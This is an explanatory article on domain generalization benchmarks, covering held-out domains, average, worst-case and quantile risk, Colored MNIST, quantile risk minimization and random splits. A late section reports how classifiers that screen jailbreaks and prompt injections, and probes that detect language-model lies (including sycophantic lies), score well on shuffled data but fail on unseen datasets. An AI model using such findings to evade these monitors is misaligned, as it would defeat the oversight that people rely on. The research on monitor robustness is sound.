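# Choosing held-out domains and measuring worst-case performance in domain generalization benchmarks

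## What held-out domains are and what a benchmark designer must choose

Domain generalization is the problem of training a machine learning model on data from several sources so that it also predicts well on sources absent from training. Researchers call each source, such as a hospital, a camera or a country, a domain, and each domain has its own data distribution. According to *Domain Generalization*, a survey by Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021), the problem entered machine learning in 2011 through the medical task of automatically sorting cells in patients' blood samples. Classifiers trained on past patients' samples did poorly on new patients, and collecting training data from each new patient was impractical. A domain generalization benchmark gathers data from a number of domains, keeps some of them out of training, and scores models on these held-out domains. The results can depend heavily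 on which domains are held out.

In ordinary machine learning practice, a researcher pools all the examples and randomly splits them into a training set and a test set, so both come from the same distribution. Such test data are in-distribution (ID). Data from a different distribution are out-of-distribution (OOD). A held-out domain supplies OOD data by design, since none of its examples appear in training.

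*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of ten practical problems, includes a classifier that detects tumours in microscope images of lymph node tissue. The images came from five hospitals, and the classifier was trained on some of the hospitals and tested on another. Half the images contained tumour tissue, so guessing would score 50%. The classifier was right on 93.2% of new images from its training hospitals and on 70.3% of images from the new one. Patients differ somewhat between hospitals, and so does the laboratory work. *Do Center Biases Propagate?* (2026) lists tissue processing, staining protocols and scanners, all of which leave marks on an image that a classifier can use as a shortcut. Larger and newer models pick up the same marks. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a prostate cancer benchmark, describes tests by de Jong and co-workers on ten large pathology models. For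 nine of the ten, the hospital an image came from could be predicted with 93–99% accuracy.

Some notation helps here. Write e for a domain and f for a model. The risk of f on e is its expected loss there,

Rₑ(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)],

where X is an input from domain e, Y is its correct label, and the loss ℓ measures how bad a prediction is. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, risk is simply the error rate, and accuracy is one minus the risk. Standard training pools the examples from all training domains and looks for the model with the lowest average loss on the pool. This is empirical risk minimization (ERM), and it makes no use of the information about which example came from which domain. Most of the specialized methods in the field do use it, in the hope of finding a pattern that holds in every training domain and so, perhaps, in a new one. As Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz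 point out in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), each method assumes that something in particular stays the same across domains, and nobody can test that assumption beforehand.

Domain generalization benchmarks often include a related problem, subpopulation shift. Koh and colleagues describe both problems by treating the data as a weighted mixture of domains. In domain generalization, the test domains have zero weight in training, whereas in subpopulation shift they all appear in training but in different proportions. For example, a filter for toxic comments may have trained on only a few comments that mention a religious minority, and so may do badly on such comments. The two problems can also occur together, as when a model that classifies land use from satellite images is tested on the same continents it trained on but in later years.

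### Colored MNIST

Nobody knows exactly what differs between two hospitals or how accurate the best possible classifier could be. A toy problem in which both are known makes the designer's choices easier to see. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) built one from MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 small grey images of handwritten digits. To make their version, Colored MNIST, they processed each image as follows.

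1. Give the image a preliminary label: 0 if the digit is between 0 and 4, and 1 if it is between 5 and 9.
2. Flip that label with probability 25%. The result is the final label, which the classifier has to predict.
3. Colour the image red if the final label is 1 and green if it is 0, but swap the colour with a probability that depends on the domain: 10% in one domain, 20% in another and 90% in the last.

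Step 2 flips the label on a quarter of the images before the colour is assigned. The digit's shape predicts only the preliminary label, so a classifier that uses only shape can be at most 75% accurate in any domain. The colour is based on the final label and agrees with it 90%, 80% or 10% of the time, depending on the domain. People usually call the last domain "−90%" because the rule "red means 1" is wrong nine times in ten there. The correlation between colour and label is spurious because it reverses in that domain, so a rule that helps in the other two fails there.

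| Fixed rule | 90% domain | 80% domain | 10% domain ("−90%") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only (red means 1) | 90% | 80% | 10% |
| Shape only, every digit read correctly | 75% | 75% | 75% |

In the original set-up, a model trains on the 90% and 80% domains and is tested on the 10% domain. In an even pool of the two training domains, colour matches the label 85% of the time and shape matches it 75% of the time. Their errors are independent given the label, so colour is more likely to be right whenever the two cues disagree. The most accurate rule for the pool therefore always follows colour, which gives ERM good reason to use it. Arjovsky and colleagues found roughly this pattern, with their ERM network reaching 87.4% accuracy on the training domains and 17.1% on the test domain. The same kind of network trained on grey images scored 73.5% and 73.0%.

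### Four choices

A designer turning data like these into a benchmark must decide which domains to include, which of them to hold out, how to combine the scores on the held-out domains, and which data researchers may use for model selection. Model selection means choosing hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, and the checkpoint, the point in training at which to keep the model. These decisions are easy to confuse, especially when people speak of "worst-case evaluation." Suppose one designer holds out the most unusual hospital in the collection and reports accuracy there, while another holds out fifty hospitals at random and reports the lowest accuracy among them. Both might say they test the worst case, but the first does so through the choice of held-out domain and the second through the way the scores are combined.

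The designer first chooses the collection of domains, and this choice alone can decide the outcome. *Towards a Better Evaluation of Out-of-Domain Generalization* (Hwang, Kang and colleagues, 2024) considers a version of Colored MNIST in which colour agrees with the label 90%, 85% and 80% of the time. The lowest accuracy of the colour rule is 80%, against 75% for the shape rule. The colour rule therefore scores higher whichever of these domains the designer holds out, and whether the score is an average or a minimum. At the other extreme, *The Two Dimensions of Worst-case Training and the Integrated Effect* (2022) proposes averaging over ten domains in which the colour correlation runs symmetrically from strongly positive to strongly negative, so the colour rule averages 50%, the same as chance.

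*Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) measured the distances between domains in standard image benchmarks and found that the domains cluster together. It also suggests that large pretrained models may have had such images in their pretraining data. If so, a domain held out of the benchmark's training data is not really unseen by these models.

Even with the collection fixed at the original three domains, the choice of which one to hold out can reverse the ranking of two trained classifiers without any change to either classifier. A classifier that goes by colour is more accurate than one that goes by shape on the 80% domain (80% to 75%), but far less accurate on the 10% domain (10% to 75%).

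In practice, the choice of held-out domain also determines which domains are left for training. Many benchmarks use a leave-one-domain-out protocol, in which each domain in turn is the test domain and the model trains on the others. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran ERM this way on Colored MNIST, it scored 72.7% with the 90% domain held out, 73.2% with the 80% domain held out and 10.0% with the 10% domain held out. With the 80% domain held out, a colour classifier would have scored 80%, but ERM had no reason to learn colour. It trained on the 90% and 10% domains, and in an even mix of those, colour agrees with the label exactly half the time, so ERM learned shape instead. A designer who held out only the 80% domain would therefore see ERM within two points of the 75% ceiling for shape and might conclude that spurious correlations don't affect it. The 10% domain is hard because both training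 domains reward the use of colour, and the correlation reverses in the test domain.

Something similar happens with real tissue. *Where slide-level foundation-model classifiers fail on atypical breast lesions* (2026) applied classifiers trained on one public collection, without adaptation, to two new sources. At a new hospital, specificity, the share of negative cases that a classifier correctly leaves unflagged, fell from 0.48–0.53 to 0.00–0.07, meaning the classifiers flagged nearly every negative case. In a second collection, from another institution and country, it fell from 0.50 to 0.22. The two sources label their cases by different rules, so differences in tissue and scanners may not fully explain the gap between them. Still, a benchmark that held out only one source would have given a quite different estimate of the drop depending on which source it was. The failure was also selective,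 as decisions involving malignancy kept their ranking at the new hospital.

Zhou and colleagues name two common ways to summarize several held-out scores, the average over held-out domains and the worst result among them. A third is a quantile, the level of performance that a model reaches on a stated share of domains, such as 90%. The three ERM scores above come from separately trained models, two of them near the ceiling and one almost always wrong. Their average, 52.0%, looks like the score of a classifier that is barely better than guessing on every domain.

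Model selection can change a score on Colored MNIST by more than fifty points. Arjovsky and colleagues designed this toy problem to test invariant risk minimization, a method that looks for features whose relation to the label is the same in all training domains. With the 10% domain held out, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz measured the method's accuracy at 10.1% when they chose hyperparameters by accuracy on spare data from the training domains, and at 65.2% when they used spare data from the test domain instead. The scores differ because colour predicts the label in the training domains, so validation data from those domains favour models that rely on colour.

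Selecting on the test domain, called oracle selection, avoids this but uses the domain that the benchmark is supposed to keep unseen. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz limited it to twenty queries per algorithm and still did not accept it as a valid way to benchmark. As a compromise, a researcher can set aside one training domain at a time for validation, or the designer can reserve additional domains for validation, separate from the training and test domains, as Koh and colleagues do.

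### A random draw or a hard choice

The most contested of the four choices is which domains to hold out. One position assumes that training and deployment domains are both drawn from a single probability distribution, called a meta-distribution. If that assumption holds, holding out domains at random gives an unbiased estimate of average performance on domains from that distribution, and the estimate becomes more precise as the number of domains grows. With few domains, the result depends heavily on which ones are picked. For example, a designer who picks one of the three Colored MNIST domains at random has a two-in-three chance of picking one on which the colour rule beats the shape rule.

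The other position focuses on worst-case performance. According to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), researchers first posed domain generalization as an average-case problem, then turned to the worst case because a model that does well on average can do badly on large groups of domains. Arjovsky and colleagues define the goal as low risk in the worst of all possible domains, including hypothetical ones. A benchmark cannot hold out every possible domain, but its designers can hold out one they expect to be hard. Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, do this with a procedure that makes test data dissimilar to the training data. Across the pathology models they tested, accuracy fell and results varied more.

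A low score on such a domain shows that the model's worst case is at least that bad, but not how often people will encounter a domain like it. Randomly drawn domains help estimate that frequency, though a good average over them doesn't show how the model performs on domains the draw missed. Researchers disagree about whether a benchmark should measure typical performance or the ways in which a model fails.

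## Average, worst-case and quantile performance over domains

Whether a benchmark should measure typical performance or failures depends on the goal for the model. Researchers have proposed three such goals. Each combines a model's risks on many domains into a single number to minimize, where Rₑ(f) is the risk of model f on domain e. The three numbers can rank the same two models differently.

### The average

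Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2011), in *Generalizing from Several Related Classification Tasks to a New Unlabeled Sample*, wanted to label a new data set with the help of several labelled ones from similar distributions. They had in mind data that fluctuate for biological or technical reasons. A later and longer treatment, *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning* (2017), describes the domains as draws from a meta-distribution, Q. The goal is to find the model with the lowest expected risk,

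E[Rₑ(f)], with e drawn from Q.

Maximizing average performance over domains makes most sense for someone who will run one model at many sites and can offset a bad result at one against good results at others. The average is also easier to estimate from a few randomly drawn domains than the worst case or a quantile. The main objection is that people at a site where the model does badly gain nothing from its good results elsewhere.

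### The maximum

Work on invariant prediction, such as invariant risk minimization (IRM), usually aims at the worst case instead:

max Rₑ(f), over all e in a set of domains E.

Arjovsky and colleagues let E include even domains in which someone has switched off the Sun. Without some limit on E, the maximum error rate over E is useless for comparing models. Suppose that for every domain, E also contains a second domain with the same images and all the labels reversed. A classifier's error rates on the two domains add up to 100%, so a classifier with a 10% error rate on the first has a 90% error rate on the second. Every classifier therefore has a worst-case error rate of at least 50%, which is the rate achieved by tossing a coin.

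Arjovsky and colleagues avoid this by restricting how domains may differ. In their simplest example, a quantity X₁ causes Y, the quantity to predict, and Y in turn causes X₂:

Y = X₁ + noise, X₂ = Y + noise.

A domain can change X₁ or X₂ in any way, for example by fixing X₂ at a million. It cannot change the expected value of Y given its causes, and the noise in Y must stay within a finite range. Since some domains make X₂ arbitrarily large, any linear predictor that puts weight on X₂ has unlimited worst-case risk, while the predictor that uses only X₁ has finite worst-case risk. This result depends on which domains E includes. If X₂ depended on Y in the same way in every domain, the best predictor would use both X₁ and X₂.

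The limit on noise also matters for benchmarks, because a hospital with unreliable labels could be the worst domain for every model. The maximum risk would then mostly measure label noise. Arjovsky and colleagues note that subtracting a baseline for each domain from its risk removes the need for this limit, since it keeps noisy domains from dominating the maximum.

Worst-case performance is a suitable measure for safety-critical uses, where success at one site cannot make up for failure at another. It is often criticized as too conservative. In *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022) argue that the worst outcomes are unlikely in practice and that models trained to guard against them lose too much performance on other domains.

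### Two classifiers, two sets of domains

The table lists the scores of the colour and shape classifiers on the three original Colored MNIST domains and on the alternative set of domains in which the correlation never reverses.

| Agreement of colour and label in the three domains | Colour: mean | Colour: minimum | Shape: mean | Shape: minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 80%, 10% | 60% | 10% | 75% | 75% |
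| 90%, 85%, 80% | 85% | 80% | 75% | 75% |

Shape does better than colour on both scores in the first set and worse on both in the second, even though colour would fail in any domain where the correlation reversed. The difficulty of a worst-case test depends on which domains were collected. Mixing the domains in the second set doesn't help, because every mixture has between 80% and 90% agreement. Hwang and colleagues propose another measure, worst+gap.

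Arjovsky and colleagues point out that, under mild conditions, a model that minimizes the largest risk over its training domains also minimizes some weighted average of those risks. In their example, such a model works at noise levels between those of the two training domains but not outside that range.

The table gives each domain equal weight, but a real meta-distribution might make the reversed domain rare. Suppose it has probability p, and the 90% and 80% domains share the rest equally. The colour classifier's expected accuracy is then 0.85 − 0.75p, which is above the shape classifier's 75% as long as p is below about 13%. The shape classifier has the higher minimum accuracy for any p above zero. Someone who finds the average too lenient and the minimum too strict may want a criterion between the two.

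### The quantile

Eastwood and colleagues propose the α-quantile of risk:

q_α(f) = the smallest t for which Pr(Rₑ(f) ≤ t) ≥ α, with e drawn from Q.

With α = 0.9, this is the lowest risk level that the model stays within on at least 90% of domains. WILDS uses a related score for its Amazon reviews, the accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile. Applied to the two classifiers, the three targets give these results:

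| Probability of the reversed domain | Expected accuracy | Accuracy reached on at least 90% of domains | Minimum accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Colour wins, 81% to 75% | Colour wins, 80% to 75% | Shape wins, 75% to 10% |
| 12% | Colour wins, 76% to 75% | Shape wins, 75% to 10% | Shape wins, 75% to 10% |
| 20% | Shape wins, 75% to 70% | Shape wins, 75% to 10% | Shape wins, 75% to 10% |

The first row also shows a weakness of quantiles. When the reversed domain has a probability of 5%, the colour classifier's 90% quantile is the same whether it gets 10% of that domain right or none of it. Eastwood and colleagues discuss an alternative in an appendix, the superquantile, which is the average risk over the worst 1 − α of domains. Half of the colour classifier's worst tenth is the reversed domain, with 90% risk, and the other half is the 80% domain, with 20% risk. The colour classifier's superquantile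 is therefore 55%, which is worse than the shape classifier's 25%.

Setting α = 1 gives the worst case, because the risk must then stay at or below t with probability one, which excludes only domains with zero probability under Q. Setting α = 0.5 gives the median, and if the mean and median are equal for every model, minimizing the median also minimizes the average.

### How quantile risk minimization works

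Eastwood and colleagues also train models to have a low quantile risk, with a method they call empirical quantile risk minimization (EQRM). It repeats the following steps.

1. Compute the model's average loss on each of the m training domains.
2. Treat these m numbers as a sample from the model's risk distribution, the distribution of Rₑ(f) when e comes from Q. Nobody then has to describe all the ways in which hospitals or cameras can differ, only how the risk varies.
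3. Smooth the sample by replacing each number with a small bell curve and averaging the curves.
4. Find the α-quantile of the smoothed distribution and adjust the model to lower it.

Without smoothing, the estimated distribution would assign zero probability to any risk above the largest one seen in training. Smoothing adds a tail above that value, and the tail is longer when the training risks are more spread out.

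A simpler version fits a single normal distribution to all the risks and minimizes the mean training risk plus z times the standard deviation, where z increases with α. In the usual Colored MNIST training domains, the colour classifier has risks of 10% and 20%, so the mean is 15% and the standard deviation is about 7 points. The shape classifier has a risk of 25% in both domains, so its standard deviation is zero. Colour has the lower score until z reaches about 1.4 (α of about 0.92), and shape has the lower score above that. Minimizing the largest training risk would instead select colour, whose largest risk is 20%, compared with 25% for shape.

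As α approaches 1, the spread gets more weight, which pushes the model towards equal risk on all training domains. In the linear example, if only the noise in Y varies between domains, the equal-risk solution predicts Y from its effect, X₂, and not from its cause. Eastwood and colleagues consider this an advantage for stable performance but a drawback for discovering causes. If the noise in X₂ also varies, no predictor has equal risk on all domains.

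On Colored MNIST, with the 10% domain held out, EQRM reached 71.4% accuracy when it started from an ordinarily trained network and 53.4% when it started from random weights. ERM reached 27.9%, and a network trained on grey digits reached 72.1%. Eastwood and colleagues used data from the test domain to choose α, as is common on this problem, trying values from 1 − e⁻¹⁰⁰ to 1 − e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Taken literally, even the lowest value would allow the model to exceed the risk level on fewer than one domain in 10⁴³. Nobody could estimate such a small probability from two training domains, so α in practice set how strongly to equalize risks.

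#### What the convergence theorem assumes

Eastwood and colleagues prove that the estimated quantile is close to the true one given enough data. With high probability, and for all models in the class at once, the estimate at level α lies within ε₁ of the true quantile at level α − ε₂, where ε₁ shrinks with more examples per domain and ε₂ shrinks with more domains.

The theorem allows the domains to differ in any way, but it assumes that they are independent draws from Q, that models generalize to new examples within each domain, and that the class of possible risk distributions isn't too rich. The last assumption is another reason for smoothing.

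The bound also requires a great many domains. In the full version, one part of the failure probability is at least 8·exp(−mε²/64), where m is the number of domains and ε is the main part of ε₂. Bringing this part below 5% with ε = 0.1 requires more than 32,000 domains. Bounds of this kind are usually pessimistic, and in a simulation with 1,000 domains, training at each α gave the lowest risk at the matching quantile. With fewer domains, the estimates became less accurate.

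Evaluating one finished model is much easier than choosing among all possible models. If the risk on each domain is known accurately, 185 randomly drawn test domains are enough to estimate the whole risk distribution to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence, by a standard inequality that Eastwood and colleagues use in their proof. With 48 domains, the margin is about 20 points. These margins hold for all quantiles at once, so they are wider than necessary for any single quantile.

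### Quantile scores on WILDS and DomainBed data

Eastwood and colleagues tested EQRM on two WILDS data sets with many test domains. One is iWildCam, where the task is to identify animal species in photographs from automatic cameras. Each camera is a domain, with 243 for training and 48 for testing. The table gives test risks for several training methods. Risk here is average loss, which can exceed 1, and lower is better.

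| Method | Mean | Median | 90% quantile | 99% quantile | Worst camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1.31 | 0.76 | 2.73 | 4.99 | 5.25 |
| IRM | 1.53 | 1.24 | 2.36 | 6.95 | 7.46 |
| EQRM, α = 0.75 | 1.05 | 0.68 | 2.35 | 4.88 | 5.45 |
| EQRM, α = 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.63 | 1.81 | 4.11 | 4.48 |
| EQRM, α = 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 2.00 | 3.44 | 3.55 |

The choice of score changes several rankings. ERM beats IRM on the mean, the median and the worst camera, but loses to it at the 90% quantile. The last two EQRM models have almost the same mean, but differ by nearly one unit on the worst camera. The differences are even harder to see in mean accuracy, where the model trained with α = 0.99 scored 71.3% and ERM scored 71.5%. A benchmark that reported only mean accuracy would show these two as nearly tied.

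The results are less clear as evidence for the training method. EQRM with α = 0.90 and α = 0.99 did best at the matching quantiles, but α = 0.90 also beat α = 0.75 at the 75% quantile. EQRM also lowered the mean, which it isn't designed to do. Eastwood and colleagues suggest that 48 cameras may be an unrepresentative sample, or that the test cameras may not come from the same meta-distribution as the training cameras. Another possible reason is that every EQRM run continued training from the finished ERM model. With 48 cameras, the 99% quantile also depends on the one or two worst cameras.

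The second data set, OGB-MolPCBA, has 43,793 test domains, each a group of molecules with a common core structure. ERM had the lowest mean risk, 0.051, against 0.053 for EQRM with α = 0.99. EQRM had lower risk than ERM at the 90% quantile (0.11 against 0.13) and on the worst domain (7.16 against 16.04). However, a domain contains only 3.6 molecules on average, so the highest risk among more than 40,000 domains may come from a few unlucky predictions and is weak evidence of the model's expected loss on molecules with that core structure.

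The five data sets that Eastwood and colleagues took from DomainBed, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's benchmark suite, have four or six domains each, too few for a meaningful quantile. Eastwood and colleagues therefore reported average accuracy, which was 64.1% for EQRM, 63.3% for ERM and 64.6% for CORAL, which aligns the statistics of features across domains. In their detailed results, EQRM beat ERM on four of the five data sets when each method is judged by the domain where it scored lowest. On OfficeHome, which contains pictures of everyday objects in four styles, EQRM gained 3.6 points over ERM on the hardest style and 1.0 on average.

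Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that specialized methods did no better than well-tuned ERM on DomainBed. Eastwood and colleagues suggest that averages probably hid the methods' advantages. Their iWildCam results show that this can happen, but not that it happened on DomainBed, which has too few domains to tell. IRM also had a worse tail than ERM on iWildCam, so looking beyond the average doesn't favor every specialized method.

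A quantile is easiest to defend when the domains were sampled with it in mind. Eastwood and colleagues imagine picking 100 US hospitals at random, training on their data with a chosen α, and deploying the model in all US hospitals, where it should succeed with probability of about α. They acknowledge that hospitals share funders and suppliers, so their data aren't fully independent, and that new hospitals may differ from existing ones. For most benchmarks, it is harder to believe that the domains were drawn from a meta-distribution. The four styles in OfficeHome, for example, are not a random sample from any identifiable population of styles.

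### Can one validation strategy serve both the average and the worst case?

The choice between average, worst-case and quantile performance would matter less if the same hyperparameters were best for all of them. In *Finding lost DG*, Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022) validate on whole domains kept out of training, rather than on spare examples from the training domains. They argue that this strategy works well for average performance and should also work for the worst case.

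1. With high probability, a model's expected risk is below a bound A. This bound is the training risk plus terms that grow with the flexibility of the model class and terms that shrink with more data and more domains.
2. By Cantelli's inequality, the risk on a randomly drawn domain is, with probability at least 1 − κ, no more than the expected risk plus √(V(1 − κ)/κ), where V is the variance of risk across domains.
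3. If losses lie between 0 and 1, V cannot exceed the expected risk, and so cannot exceed A. This gives a second bound, A + √(A(1 − κ)/κ), which covers all but a share κ of domains.
4. The second bound rises whenever A does. The regularization strength with the lowest A therefore also has the lowest second bound.

The steps are valid, but they compare upper bounds, and the actual risks may be ordered differently. Step 3 ignores how much risk varies between domains. For the same two classifiers, with a 12% probability of the reversed domain and κ = 0.1, the expected risk is 24% for colour and 25% for shape, so if A equals the expected risk, both bounds are lower for colour. But colour is wrong 90% of the time in 12% of domains. Cantelli's inequality with the true variances gives bounds of about 98% for colour and 25% for shape, which is the correct order.

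The bounds are also very loose. For δ = 0.05, the bound on expected risk holds with probability 1 − 2δ = 0.9. With three training domains, one sampling term in A alone is then 2.35, although no loss can exceed 1. Li and colleagues rely on the location of a bound's minimum, not its value, but a bound this far above the actual risk need not be lowest where the risk is lowest.

Actual risks should follow the bounds when the candidate models differ mainly in overall quality, so that the spread between domains stays about the same or grows with the mean. Candidates may often differ in this way when a researcher adjusts a single regularization setting. This is less likely when they rely on different features, as the colour and shape classifiers do.

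Li and colleagues trained linear classifiers on six data sets, mostly on features from a fixed pretrained image model, and varied only the regularization strength. The strength that gave the best performance on the worst held-out domain was very close to the one that gave the best average performance.

They then chose the setting using each of two validation strategies, one based on whole held-out domains and the other on spare examples from the training domains. Their detailed results contain eleven comparisons of the two strategies. In seven, the strategy with the better average also scored better on its worst domain. The worst-domain scores tied in one comparison, and the order reversed in three, twice by only 0.2 points.

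The third reversal was larger and occurred on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, with the smaller of two pretrained models. Validation on whole domains gave a better average (73.0% against 71.6%) but a worse result on sketches, the hardest domain (44.1% against 46.4%). When sketches are the test domain, only photographs, paintings and cartoons are available for validation, and the setting that works best for those may not be the best for sketches.

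## What random splits show and what they hide

Researchers use the term "random split" for two different procedures. Suppose a designer has 1,000 images from each of 20 hospitals. One procedure shuffles all 20,000 images and sets aside a fifth of them, so each hospital contributes about 800 images to training and about 200 to the test set. The other draws four hospitals at random and sets aside all their images, so the model trains on the other 16. Both test sets contain 4,000 images, but the first measures performance on new images from the training hospitals, while the second measures performance on hospitals the model hasn't seen.

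The shuffled test set estimates performance on further images from the same 20 hospitals. The quantity is a weighted average of risks,

Σ wₑ Rₑ(f), summed over the training domains,

where wₑ is domain e's share of the examples. A test set of whole hospitals estimates the expected risk on a new domain, E[Rₑ(f)] with e drawn from the meta-distribution Q, as long as the hospitals can count as draws from Q. For a model that will only ever run at the hospitals it trained on, shuffling is the right choice. For any other model it can mislead badly. The tumour classifier in WILDS did far worse at a new hospital than on new images from its training hospitals, and a shuffled split would have shown only the better result.

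### Shuffled sentences

Language researchers took up shuffling for a different reason. For years they had ranked systems on one fixed division of a corpus, the "standard split", and a ranking could be an accident of that division. Gorman and Bedrick (2019), in *We need to talk about standard splits*, checked this for part-of-speech taggers, programs that label each word as a noun, a verb and so on. They chose nine taggers whose reported accuracy had been the best of its time on the standard split of a collection of Wall Street Journal articles. Six ran without serious errors, and on the standard split they ranked in the published order, with a statistically significant difference between every pair.

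Gorman and Bedrick then retrained and retested the six taggers on 20 random splits. Most of the ranking stayed the same, except for the Stanford tagger's lead over a tagger called LAPOS. The Stanford tagger had won by 97.35% to 97.22% on the standard split, but it was significantly better in only one of the 20 random splits. On a re-annotated version of the articles, it was never significantly better and scored lower in 14 splits.

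Accuracy was also slightly higher on the random splits, which Gorman and Bedrick attribute to shuffling sentences rather than whole documents. In the standard split, for example, the word "asbestos" occurs 15 times in a single training document and once in the test set. Shuffling spreads the sentences of such a document across the training and test sets, which makes the two sets more alike. Repeated shuffling therefore shows whether a ranking holds when the same articles are divided differently, but not how the taggers would do on another newspaper.

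Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020) tested that on seven language tasks in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*. For each task, they compared random splits with new samples from similar sources, such as articles from another news agency, other books, or headlines from a later year. They also tried two kinds of deliberately biased split. One put the longest sentences in the test set. The other, which they call adversarial, made the test data unlike the training data by picking a random point in a map of sentence features and using its nearest neighbours as the test set. The table gives the share of a simple baseline's errors that each system removed, so higher is better.

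| Task | Random split | Longest sentences | Adversarial split | New sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | 0.962 | 0.960 | 0.944 | 0.927 |
| Recognizing which word a sentence contains | 0.527 | 0.232 | 0.250 | 0.279 |
| Detecting swapped words | 0.808 | 0.695 | 0.706 | 0.450 |
| Headline generation | 0.095 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.069 |
| Emoji prediction | 0.125 | 0.196 | −0.040 | 0.091 |
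| News classification | 0.681 | 0.720 | 0.634 | 0.618 |

The seventh task, estimating translation quality, is scored by error, which rose from 0.626 on random splits to 0.767 on the new sample. Random splits were thus too optimistic on all seven tasks. Adversarial splits came closer to the new-sample results overall, with a mean squared error of 0.011 against 0.030 for random splits, though more than half of the random splits' squared error comes from the swapped-word task alone. On emoji prediction and headline generation, the random split was off by only about three points, and the adversarial split was off by at least as much.

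The choice of split also changed which system scored higher. Removing the tagger's last layer, which scores a whole sequence of tags together, lowered its result on random splits from 0.962 to 0.952 but raised it on the new sample from 0.927 to 0.930. A researcher who relied on random splits would have kept a layer that slightly hurts performance on another news source. Søgaard and colleagues concede that differences between annotators could explain the tagging results, but not the results on the other tasks. They call the new samples in-domain because any user would expect a decent system to cope with them, but a domain generalization benchmark would usually treat another news agency as a separate domain.

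### Safety classifiers and lie detectors

The gap is at least as large for classifiers that screen the prompts people send to language models. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) uses 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts in total, some harmless and some attacks. The attacks include jailbreaks, which try to get a model to break its safety rules, and prompt injections, which hide instructions in material the model will read. The classifiers use a language model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing a prompt. Fomin scored them by AUC (also written AUROC), the probability that a classifier ranks a random attack above a random harmless prompt, which is 0.5 for guessing.

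Shuffled cross-validation, in which each fifth of the pooled prompts takes a turn as the test set, gave an AUC of 0.996 with activations from Llama-3.1-8B. Leaving out one whole dataset at a time gave 0.912. Across four language models, the gap between the two methods ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

One likely reason is that six of the datasets contain only attacks and five contain only harmless prompts. A classifier that recognizes which of these datasets a prompt came from can label it correctly, and a separate classifier identified the source dataset 96.6% of the time. This can't be the whole explanation, since the gap was still 12.5 points on five datasets that mix attacks with harmless prompts. Fomin also removed 14 features that seemed to depend on particular datasets, but this changed the AUC by only a tenth of a point, so he does not claim that such shortcuts cause the gap. Some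 of the gap may come from the scoring, because the 0.912 was calculated by pooling the outputs of separately trained classifiers, whose scores may not share a scale.

Results varied widely across held-out datasets. The Llama-based classifiers caught 42.8% of the harmful requests in one dataset and passed 99.6% of the harmless prompts in another. On a set of injection attacks against AI agents, the Llama-3.1-8B classifier caught 98.9% and the smaller Qwen-3.5-2B classifier caught none, although both had cross-validation AUCs above 0.99.

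Researchers train simple classifiers, called probes, on a model's activations to detect when the model is lying. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, built three deception datasets and trained probes on each, using four sizes of Google's Gemma 3 model. On examples held out from their own training dataset, the probes had AUCs between 0.98 and 1.00. On the other two datasets, the AUCs ranged from 0.147 to 0.874. An AUC well below 0.5 means the probe tended to rate honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

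Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found a more selective failure. Probes trained on true and false statements of one type, such as empirical facts or logical inferences, transferred well to the other types. They scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which a model changes its answer to agree with the user, and on a dataset where the user has asked for false statements. Training on all the datasets together restored high scores everywhere, but because that training included every kind of lie tested, the scores are little evidence of how the probes would do on a new kind.

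A drop on a held-out dataset may also mean that the dataset is harder. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection* separates the two explanations by testing probes on three target datasets in two ways.

In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026), probes trained on other data had AUCs of 0.874, 0.706 and 0.606 on the three targets, while cross-validated probes trained on the targets reached 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869. The activations contained the information needed, but the transferred probes had learned to use other information.

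Not every detector fails this way, but scores on shuffled data alone can't show which ones do. *DRIFT* (2026) trained a detector of untruthful answers on one of four datasets at a time, and most AUCs on the other three stayed between 0.72 and 0.88, even when the detector was given only the question. By contrast, *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) found that every method it tested did no better than chance on unseen data.

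### The argument for drawing whole domains at random

Holding out whole domains solves the problem of shared sources, but it doesn't determine which domains to hold out. The argument for choosing them at random has four premises.

1. The domains where people will use the model are draws from a meta-distribution Q.
2. The test domains are draws from the same Q, and nobody has used them to train the model or choose its settings.
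3. The test examples from each domain are a random sample of that domain, so the measured risk is correct on average.
4. The goal is average performance, with every domain counting equally.

Under these premises, the mean measured risk over k test domains is an unbiased estimate of E[Rₑ(f)], even if k is one and no matter how the domains differ from each other. Li and colleagues rely on this when they recommend validating on held-out domains, and they note that unused examples from the training domains give an optimistic estimate. They add that the worst-case risk typically has no unbiased estimate. Apart from measurement error, the highest risk in a sample of domains can be lower than the true maximum but never higher.

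The first premise requires only that Q exists and that the designer can sample from it, so it can hold even when Q is unknown, which Eastwood and colleagues acknowledge is often the case. Sampling from Q is hard, though, because few designers have a list of all hospitals to draw from. The second premise becomes less plausible when researchers compare dozens of methods on the same few test domains and keep the winner. A smaller flaw of leave-one-domain-out testing is that each score belongs to a model trained without one of the domains, not to the final model trained on all of them.

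An unbiased estimate can still be far off in any single benchmark. With k independent test domains, the standard error of the mean risk is σ/√k, where σ is the standard deviation of risk across domains. For the colour classifier from Colored MNIST, with a 5% chance of drawing the reversed domain, σ is about 17 points. The standard error is then about 8.5 points with four test domains and about 2.5 with 48.

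### A dispute among mapmakers

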